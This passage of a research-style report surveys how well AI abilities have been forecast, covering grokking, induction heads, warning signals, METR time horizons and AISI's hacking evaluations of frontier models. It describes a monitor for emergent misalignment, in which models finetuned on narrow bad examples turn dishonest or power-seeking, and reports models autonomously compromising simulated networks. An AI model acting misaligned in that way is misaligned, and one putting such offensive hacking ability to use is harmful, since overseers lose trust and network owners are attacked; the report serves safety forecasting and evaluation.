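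Some evidence suggests that forecasts can extend into this later stage. Patel and colleagues followed OLMo-3-7B-Think, a version of the same model trained further for reasoning, and predicted their proxy measures at nearly twice the amount of that training. The average error was 3.8% of the range over which each measure had moved, slightly above the 3% for pretraining. The measures also rose with the model's benchmark scores, with an average correlation of 0.84. Koh and colleagues report that their measure, taken from a small pretrained model, still tracked the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model after the larger model had trained on worked examples. Both results are encouraging, but a twofold extension of one training run is a modest test, and neither group tried to predict what an untried kind of reinforcement learning would add.

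Reinforcement learning may make surprises less likely in one respect, because the developer chooses the problems. A company that trains a model on thousands of programming tasks knows which ability to expect, though not how strong it will be. It is harder to predict how far the skill will carry over to tasks that nobody trained for. For example, a model trained to repair software might also get better at breaking into it.

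## Whether a network shows signs before an ability appears

Abilities can also appear abruptly while a single model is training. A developer who predicted such a jump could pause training first, without having to extrapolate from smaller models. Researchers have studied this mostly in very small networks, because they can repeat a training run hundreds of times and examine in detail how the finished network works. They have found that a jump often follows a long period of gradual internal change, but that this change is hard to recognise without already knowing what the network will learn.

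### Grokking and hidden progress

In grokking, one of Steinhardt's examples of emergence, a network memorises its training examples long before it can handle new ones. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, to divide numbers modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network trained on half of all possible problems and answered those almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, a step being one adjustment of its parameters. Its score on the other half barely rose for a long time, and it needed nearly a million steps to get almost all of them right. Power and colleagues chose settings that made the delay especially long.

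Accuracy on the training problems did not help predict the jump, because it was already close to perfect. On one more complicated formula, the networks memorised the training problems but did not generalise in the time available, even when they trained on 95% of all the problems. During the plateau, a network that is about to generalise can therefore have the same scores as one that will not generalise by the end of training.

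*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) investigated whether training on such a plateau amounts to a random search. In the problem it used, each input is a string of, say, 50 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the numbers at three fixed positions. The network has to find out which three. There are 19,600 possibilities, and a guess that includes only two of the right positions predicts the answer no better than a coin toss.

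Most of the networks showed a long plateau followed by a rapid fall in errors. A random search would sometimes succeed early by luck, but Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million trials. They found that training updates favour the relevant positions very slightly from the start. Repeated updates amplify this advantage until it affects the answers. For a simplified network, they proved that almost all the training time passes before the error rate falls below 49%.

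"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" uses the term "hidden progress measure" for a quantity that reveals a network's gradual progress before its error rate improves. One example is the largest change in any parameter since training began, which grew steadily while the error rate stayed flat.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found hidden progress in a network that had grokked addition modulo 113. They first worked out how the network did the addition. It turned each number a into angles of the form 2πka/113, using five values of k, and added two numbers by adding their angles. Sums of 113 or more wrapped around correctly because a full turn brings an angle back to where it started.

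Knowing the method, they could measure how much the network relied on it. They deleted the parts of its output that corresponded to the five values of k and recorded how much worse it did on the training problems. This deletion should barely affect a network that has memorised its answers, but it should ruin one that is adding angles. The results divided training into three phases (an epoch is one pass through the training data):

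| Epochs | What happens inside the network | Performance on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training problems | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | It gradually builds the angle method | Poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | It loses the memorised answers | Rises suddenly to almost perfect |

The network had therefore learned its method well before the jump. The jump came when weight decay, which shrinks parameters during training, removed the memorised answers.

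Nanda and colleagues could not have warned of the jump, though, because they learned which five values of k to look for by analysing the finished network. They also acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier stages of training.

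It is also unclear how much grokking occurs in large language models, which are trained on most of their text only once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten saved versions of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model. They report many local cases, in which the loss on a group of training texts levelled off and accuracy on related benchmark questions rose later. OLMoE passes each input through a selection of its subnetworks, and while the loss was flat, the selections for different inputs became more alike. This similarity tracked benchmark scores. But Li and colleagues grouped the questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, which would make each group's accuracy curve steeper whatever the cause, and ten saved versions are too few to show how abrupt a change was.

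### The role of chance

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 networks of each size on addition, identical except for the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. They trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. All the networks of the smallest sizes failed. At many larger sizes, some did well and others badly, with few in between. As size increased further, the share that did well rose gradually.

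This can create an apparent jump between two sizes. Suppose that 20% of networks succeed at one size and 70% at the next. A researcher who trains one network of each size has a 56% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, and might conclude that only the larger size can do the task. There was also a real threshold below which no network succeeded, but it was well below the size at which most networks did.

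Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5. Training it from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values 80 times and trained each copy further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some copies of the 500-million-parameter version scored almost zero because they did not give valid multiple-choice answers, while others did at least as well as random guessing. All the copies of a version three times as large were in or near the higher group. The copies differed mostly in whether they had learned the answer format, which is a much more basic ability than the knowledge MMLU is supposed to test.

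These results are a problem for both sides of the dispute. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues used continuous metrics, so a harsh scoring rule cannot explain it. But the overall training loss formed a single smooth cluster, so a developer who looked only at loss would have no reason to suspect that there were two kinds of model. This makes it harder to rely on smooth curves to predict abilities.

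A jump between two models is weaker evidence than it seems that the ability requires the larger size. Some of the jumps reported in 2022 might have looked different with another random seed. Similarly, if a developer trains a model and finds no dangerous ability, a second run of the same design might still produce one. A forecast would therefore have to give the probability that an ability appears as well as how strong it will be if it does. Frontier developers can't afford to train dozens of copies to estimate that probability, and nobody knows whether full-sized training runs vary as much as these small ones.

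### Induction heads

The most thoroughly studied jump in language models is in the simple ability to continue repeated text. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a document and "Marie" appears again later, the model should predict "Curie". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how a transformer does this with two attention heads, components that move information between tokens.

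The first, called a previous-token head, records at each token which token came before it, so "Curie" is marked as following "Marie". When "Marie" appears again, an induction head in a later layer finds the token with that mark and raises the probability that "Curie" comes next. A one-layer network can't do this, because the induction head needs the previous-token head's output from an earlier layer.

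Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, early in training, in transformers with more than one layer. At the same time, the models gain most of their ability to use earlier text to predict later text. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that this happened after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the 34 models Olsson and colleagues studied.

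Training settings affect when an induction head forms. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) showed that in a simplified transformer, the time this takes grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. However, a formula based only on the settings gives the same answer for every random seed. Forecasting a particular run requires looking inside the network for a precursor, and the obvious candidate is the previous-token head.

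### Howe's forecasts

Howe tested whether that precursor could give a usable warning, and scored the warnings the way weather forecasts are scored. The main experiment used 30 two-layer networks, trained on an artificial language in which sequences sometimes recurred. An alarm went off when a measure of previous-token attention reached 0.10. The ability counted as present once a repetition lowered the network's loss by 2, which makes the correct token about seven times as probable.

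The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the random seed. Across runs, the alarms went off in almost the same order as the ability appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training up to that point.

For comparison, Howe tried a rule that raised an alarm when training loss fell below a threshold, and picked the best threshold in hindsight. Its rank correlation was also 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps and at worst it was 25 steps late, so it was detecting the jump as it happened. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that a rule gives useful warning. Howe also found that the networks' small early improvements at copying were unrelated to when the jump came.

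Howe used half of the networks to develop a forecast that the ability would arrive between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The forecast was right for all 15 of the other networks. This is a little less impressive than the correlation suggests, because the arrival times did not vary much. Guessing step 6,525 for every network would have been wrong by at most 875 steps, and using the alarm reduced that margin to about 150.

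Howe ran the next tests blind, fixing the rule in a public record before training networks with new settings. The tests included runs in which the ability could not form, either because the text contained no repetition or because the network had only one layer.

| Test | Arrivals within the forecast range | False alarms where the ability could not form |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings (not blind) | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
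| Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

Howe then tried to make the rule fail. In the original languages, a network could predict the next token from the current one, so previous-token heads were useful only for repetitions. Howe built a new language in which the token before the current one also helped predict the next. Previous-token heads formed in every network, including those that could not develop the copying ability, so the rule gave a false alarm in all 10 runs of those networks.

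A rule that required both the internal precursor and some early improvement at copying gave no false alarms in the same 10 runs. In 10 other networks that did gain the ability, it ranked the arrival times in the correct order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The trap language is probably the more realistic test, since in ordinary English the previous word nearly always helps predict the next one.

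The fixed lead of 975 steps did not hold when Howe changed the pace of training. Halving the learning rate, which determines the size of each adjustment, made the gap between the alarm and the ability's arrival about 2.3 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm typically came about 84% of the way to the arrival, so an alarm at step 10,000 would mean an arrival at around step 11,900. This proportional rule passed its own blind test, with all 5 arrivals in the forecast range, but Howe has no explanation for the proportion.

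Real language models provide some evidence too. In saved versions of three families of public models, the previous-token head always appeared before the ability to copy. One version of OLMo-2, saved after 1 billion tokens of training, had the head but couldn't copy at all. This confirms the order, but these models can't be used to test forecasts for individual seeds, because developers usually release only one run for each set of settings.

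### Warnings without a known mechanism

Howe's method depends on years of research into how one ability works. A signal that didn't require such knowledge would be much more useful, and a few researchers have looked for one. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures how much the result of training on two batches of examples depends on which batch comes first. In networks learning to track nested brackets, this measure rose sharply before all 15 cases of grokking. In networks learning to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions, it did so before 11 of 12. When training was slow, the signal appeared 3% to 10% of the way to grokking.

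Such an early signal is useful only if it does not also appear in networks that will never generalise. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tests several signals on a simple type of network. One signal rose early in all 15 networks that grokked, but also in all 5 that were trained on random answers and so had nothing to generalise. Only one of the 63 combinations of signals and settings gave early warning every time without false alarms, and with that many attempts, one success could easily be luck.

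Howe also found that a promising signal was unreliable. The signal did not depend on knowing the right answers, and it first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning of grokking. In a follow-up test, it gave false alarms and was responding largely to changes Howe had made to the training procedure. Another forecaster, which Howe had tuned to avoid false alarms under normal training, gave no warning once the procedure changed. This is a serious weakness because companies constantly change how they train their models.

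The most relevant test on larger models concerns a behaviour called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for this in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The monitor tracks how a model's internal activity shifts along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking.

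The monitor missed only 1.8% of the checkpoints (saved versions of a model) that behaved dangerously and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. But it rarely gave advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the change in behaviour 4 times, at the same checkpoint 16 times and afterwards 4 times. It is still useful for control by feedback because it takes fewer resources to run than repeated behavioural tests. It also transferred poorly to one 14-billion-parameter model, where it missed every dangerous checkpoint until Nghiem and colleagues recalibrated it.

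### From small networks to frontier models

Howe's experiments are good evidence that an abrupt jump in ability can be predicted. They also support a version of the claim that progress is gradual, since the precursor developed before the ability appeared. But the method predicts only when a named ability will arrive in a small network, given a known mechanism, and Howe does not claim that it is ready for frontier models.

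If we optimistically assume that the same proportion holds for a dangerous ability that would arrive 90 days into a large training run, the alarm would come on about day 76, two weeks before the ability. That is too late to build safeguards that take six months, but early enough to pause the run, and the developer could extend the pause for as long as it was willing to wait. But pausing costs money, so a company would need to know how often alarms are false. Howe could measure that by training networks in which the ability could not form, whereas a frontier developer usually has one expensive run and nothing to compare it with.

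The lack of known precursors is a bigger obstacle. Researchers understand induction heads because they could dissect small models that already had them. Hacking into a network probably depends on many mechanisms, and nobody has identified a component that reliably forms first. Researchers also can't study the finished mechanism behind an ability that no model has yet. Internal warnings would therefore work best after one company had developed a dangerous ability, found its precursor and published it, so that the next company to develop the ability could watch for it.

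## How well the abilities of frontier models have been foreseen

Researchers have tested most forecasting methods on small networks, or on larger models whose scores they already knew. Forecasting a frontier model's results before anyone knows them is a harder test. People have published such forecasts for about five years, and AI has usually improved faster than they expected.

### Early forecasts of test scores

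For Steinhardt's competition in August 2021, professional forecasters predicted the best scores that any model would reach on several benchmarks by the end of June 2022. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters' central prediction was 12.7%, and they did not expect models to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt thought their MATH forecast surprisingly optimistic, but the best score by the June 2022 deadline was 50.3%. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, predicting 57.1% when the result was 67.5%.

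The top MATH score came from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Minerva also made many attempts at each problem and gave the most common answer. The forecasters were therefore wrong partly because they didn't foresee that Google would decide to work on mathematics, which they could not have learned by extrapolating from past scores.

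### How long a task a model can finish

A score out of 100 stops being informative once models approach full marks, so many forecasters now prefer a measure with no fixed ceiling. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, times how long skilled people take over a set of software tasks. It then estimates the length of task at which a given model succeeds half the time, and calls this the model's time horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for several models:

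| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

On these figures, the horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, a little faster than every four months between o1 and GPT-5, and every three months after that. The last step deserves little weight because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few it could fail. At one doubling every four months, that range spans 15 months of progress.

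A trend like this gives people a date to prepare for, if its slope holds. If models can do one-hour tasks today and the horizon doubles every eight months, they will reach 16-hour tasks in 32 months. If the true doubling time is four months, they will get there in 16 months, and anyone who planned on eight will have half the time they expected. A forecaster who has to keep shortening the doubling time repeats this mistake, even though each curve fitted the past well.

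METR's trend has been fairly stable by this standard. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, fitted a trend to METR's results for the length of the tasks that models complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with the newest model included. Growth sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and then stayed at about the same rate for a year and a half.

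The slope is also more reliable than any single point on the chart. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or nearly five months of progress at the current pace.

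Time horizon is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the gain from GPT-4 to o1 was in the easier range. Later doublings were harder but took less time, so the chart probably understates how much progress has sped up.

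METR published a new version in November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast based on coding tasks could be accurate for coding but badly wrong about these other tasks.

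### A general index, and the pace inside Anthropic

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale meant to track general ability. Anthropic keeps its own version for its models. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

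People keep revising their estimates of the speed-up in AI R&D, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the documentation for a Haiku model had put it at about 1.7. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a figure between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

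The latest increase came partly from adding models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz concedes that, on public models alone, one could make a case for a single step up in spring 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. An outside forecaster working from public scores could have missed the acceleration without making any mistakes. A government that relies on such forecasters could miss it too, unless companies share their internal results.

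METR considered more computing power as an explanation and ruled it out. This is a problem for forecasts based on scaling laws, because if progress comes mostly from better methods rather than larger training runs, a forecaster has to predict how fast researchers will find those methods and, increasingly, how much AI will help them.

### The AI Security Institute's estimates for hacking

Hacking is the best test of foresight among the dangerous abilities, because people named it as a danger years ago and have measured it closely since. AISI has tracked it since 2023. In one of its measures, which copies METR's method, models try to find and exploit weaknesses in small self-contained systems. AISI estimates how long a task can be, in expert working time, for each model to complete it 80% of the time. It limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that the results are comparable.

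In November 2025, AISI first estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology published the figure the next month in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend implied.

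AISI did not give a third, even shorter doubling time in its May post, though some accounts describe one. It wrote that it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Its tests could not have settled the matter, because the suite had only six tasks of eight hours or longer and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

A rough calculation shows how far out the earlier slopes were. By AISI's estimate, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could manage 16-minute tasks. Eight hours is 30 times as long, or about five doublings. At eight months each, models would have got there around the end of 2028, and at 4.7 months each, in the summer of 2027. Mythos Preview was doing such tasks by the spring of 2026. (Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best hacker of its day, so the true error is probably somewhat smaller.)

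AISI called its curve an imperfect model and said it was not a prediction. It had also checked that no single AI model was responsible for the result, since leaving out any one of them gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The pace later changed, and that range did not allow for this because it reflected only uncertainty about the past.

Other researchers saw the same acceleration. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by the firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals for comparison. The study estimated that these capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. A single trend line fitted to the whole period would have understated the recent pace.

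### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. AISI was then using two simulations of long, many-stage attacks. One was a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. No earlier model had finished it, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

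The average number of steps completed rose much less sharply. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. Partial credit makes progress look more gradual here, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, because a long task succeeds only if nearly every step does. But it would have been hard to turn an average of 16 steps into a forecast, because the models may have been getting stuck at one difficult step or at many, and the two cases imply quite different dates for the first complete attack.

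AISI then tested a later version of the same model, which finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also finished the other simulation, which neither the earlier version nor any other model had finished. A forecast tied to release dates would have missed this gain because it came between two versions of one model.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but that nobody could yet say how it would do against good defences.

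To estimate how surprising Mythos Preview was, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and extended the straight line that models had followed since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). On the central estimate, someone who had relied on the trend to plan for this level of capability would have been ready in November rather than April.

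Those benchmarks mostly test whether a model can write code to exploit a flaw that somebody has already found. It is much less clear whether Mythos Preview was also a leap forward in discovering flaws. Twenty-one large organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to find them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much effort. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model.

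The 7-month figure is also a judgement made in hindsight. Two of the benchmarks that separated Mythos Preview most clearly from GPT-5.5 were new, and scores on several older ones were already close to the maximum, so a forecaster in March 2026 could not have drawn the same graph. The scores do show that the model was ahead of trend, but nobody had published a trend line for this index that people could have used to prepare.

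The surprise was also fairly narrow. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Marcus cites a graph on which Mythos was not far off trend on Epoch's general index, and he takes this as a reason for calm. It could equally be a reason to worry about relying on general indices, because an index can stay close to its trend while one of the abilities it measures jumps. Ganguli and colleagues made the same point about loss in 2022.

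### Where the hacking skill came from

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview's hacking skills emerged from general improvements in the model. If so, this is close to what proponents of the control argument fear, which is that a dangerous ability will arise as a by-product.

In a blog post soon after the announcement, the AI researcher Beren Millidge guessed that Anthropic had in fact trained the model directly on hacking, using reinforcement learning. Hacking suits this method well, because there is plenty of free software to practise on and it is much easier to check whether an attack worked than to devise one. Anthropic had also built hacking tests for its safety work, and could have turned them into training exercises without much trouble.

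Millidge's main evidence is the pattern of scores, with huge gains in hacking, substantial ones in programming and smaller ones almost everywhere else. In Millidge's experience, a sharp gain in one skill usually means that the developer targeted it, whereas a bigger model tends to be modestly better at everything.

The pattern is suggestive, but it also fits Anthropic's account. Writing an exploit is a kind of programming, so a company that trains a model heavily on programming might expect its hacking to improve too. Hacking could improve more than programming if a few missing skills had been holding it back. Millidge had no inside information and called his inference highly speculative. Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, but it has a reason to prefer saying that it did not teach the model to hack. On the public evidence, Anthropic's direct statement should probably count for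 somewhat more than an inference from scores.

The dispute matters because the two accounts differ on who was surprised. If Millidge is right, outsiders were surprised by something Anthropic had chosen to do, and the company could have warned them or not done it. The ability would then be poor evidence that AI development is hard to control, at least for the developer. Even on Anthropic's account, the company deliberately made its models better programmers, and the link between programming and hacking is well known. But nobody seems to have known how much hacking ability a given amount of programming skill would bring.

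Millidge's account is less reassuring about other developers. If targeted training was enough, other companies could do the same with smaller models, and Millidge expected that openly available models could reach a similar level within a year. Forecasters would then have to predict what dozens of developers might decide to train for, which is at least as difficult as extrapolating a trend.

### GPT-6 Astra and the hardest test

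After Mythos Preview, AISI needed a harder test and spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it had no planted route for the attacker to find. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. A fault unrelated to the model cut the twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive,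 Henry de Zoete, said of the simulation, "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the conditions favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards were off. The network had automated defences, but no person or AI system was watching it or responding to the attack, and AISI had turned off one set of protections that did not work properly in the simulation. Unlike most real organisations' networks, it was small and had no cloud services. A setup mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no login details.

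That mistake makes AISI's forecast harder to judge, because the institute predicted that models would fail at the network it had designed, and they succeeded at a somewhat easier one. The mistake can't explain the difference between the models, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed under the same test conditions. AISI regards the results as a minimum, because a larger budget or better supporting software might have improved them.

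Zero Energy is a good example of a test that makes progress look as abrupt as possible. One model never succeeded and the next always did, so all that anyone can learn from the success rate is that the threshold lay somewhere between them. The security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on a wider range of problems, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a more graded picture:

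| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Finding new flaws in real systems, "Easy" | 14% | 63% |
| The same, "Medium" | 15% | 30% |
| The same, "Hard" | 17% | 39% |
| The same, "Elite" | 0% | 0% |

These are large gains for one generation of models, but GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly already capable of some serious hacking. Mythos 5 had reached 36.7% on the many-stage test in June, according to figures collected by Epoch AI, so Astra's 59% would not have been a complete surprise to anyone following that test. The results also show how poorly people judge what will be difficult for AI. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the problems Irregular had labelled hard than on those labelled easy.

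A gradual measure did rise before the jump. AISI's own specialists had access to this kind of evidence and had already seen Mythos Preview beat their expectations, yet they still expected Zero Energy to last into 2027. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report on the announcement, relays AISI's admission that progress had outrun its forecasts even though it kept raising them throughout the year. This is the strongest single piece of evidence against the claim that gradual progress lets people see dangers coming, because the specialists saw the direction of progress and still got the date wrong.

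### What OpenAI had predicted

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy dating from December 2023, sorts dangerous abilities into levels. A model reaches Critical, the top level for hacking, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

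On 7 August 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. OpenAI later concluded that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both met the threshold, and AISI considered that its own December results supported this.

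OpenAI reached its conclusion the night before the notice, based on internal evaluations "over the past few days". The notice mentions no forecast from before training. OpenAI might have made one privately, but in 2023 it said it planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before large training runs, and it would have had an obvious reason to publish a successful prediction of its first Critical model. Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview likewise describes something the company found in a model and mentions no successful forecast of it.

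OpenAI has sometimes given earlier warning. In June 2025, it announced stronger safeguards for biology as its models approached the High threshold. This required only a rough sense that the next models would be better, which may be as much as one can expect. That seems to have been enough here because the models were improving at a pace the company could follow.

OpenAI knew in 2023 that models' hacking abilities could become dangerous, and had written down what to look for at the most dangerous level. It did not know when the abilities would become dangerous, and found out by testing a model that already existed.

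### Forecasts of automated AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its predictions with numbers and dates and revises them in public, so its record is unusually easy to check.

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project shortened its assumed doubling time for METR's horizon from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his central date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had moved only slightly earlier. They had better methods and more evidence, and felt somewhat more confident.

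The confidence lasted less than three months. In its report on Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these estimates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of theirs, had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4%.

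All of them now think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

An event with a 4% chance should happen occasionally, so one miss does not prove that the model was bad. The group does not make that defense. It is looking for what it got wrong and has reached no firm conclusion. Its new methods also give different central dates for the automated researcher, ranging from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. That span is much shorter than forecasters would have given a few years ago, but it is still long for somebody deciding whether to build safeguards first.

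The new forecast also depends heavily on METR's estimate, which outsiders can't fully check. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, including most of what METR had found most convincing. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks the group should have changed its mind months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration.

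### Forecasts that ran too high

Not every forecast has been too low. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. Benchmarks favour well-defined tasks that a computer can mark, but most jobs are messier.

OpenAI's figures for its own researchers support the first part of this. In February 2026, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks half the time. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Somebody who had applied METR's figure directly to OpenAI's research would have expected far too much, even months later.

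But the success rates in the same data had risen very rapidly, from 23% and 13% in March. Naam's stronger claim is that, for tasks agents complete 80% of the time, OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Reliable work seems to be lagging behind occasional success. That is a serious drawback for an employer, but it is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker who fails four times out of five can usually try again.

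### The record for each kind of prediction

Forecasts of the general level of ability have been the most accurate. METR's trend has held since late 2024, and people who extended it would have had a reasonable idea of how good models would be at programming a year later. The main exception is Anthropic's large acceleration. If it lasts, the company will reach in one year a level that would have taken two years on the old trend. General forecasts are useful for deciding whether to prepare, but they have not been accurate enough to show when to do it.

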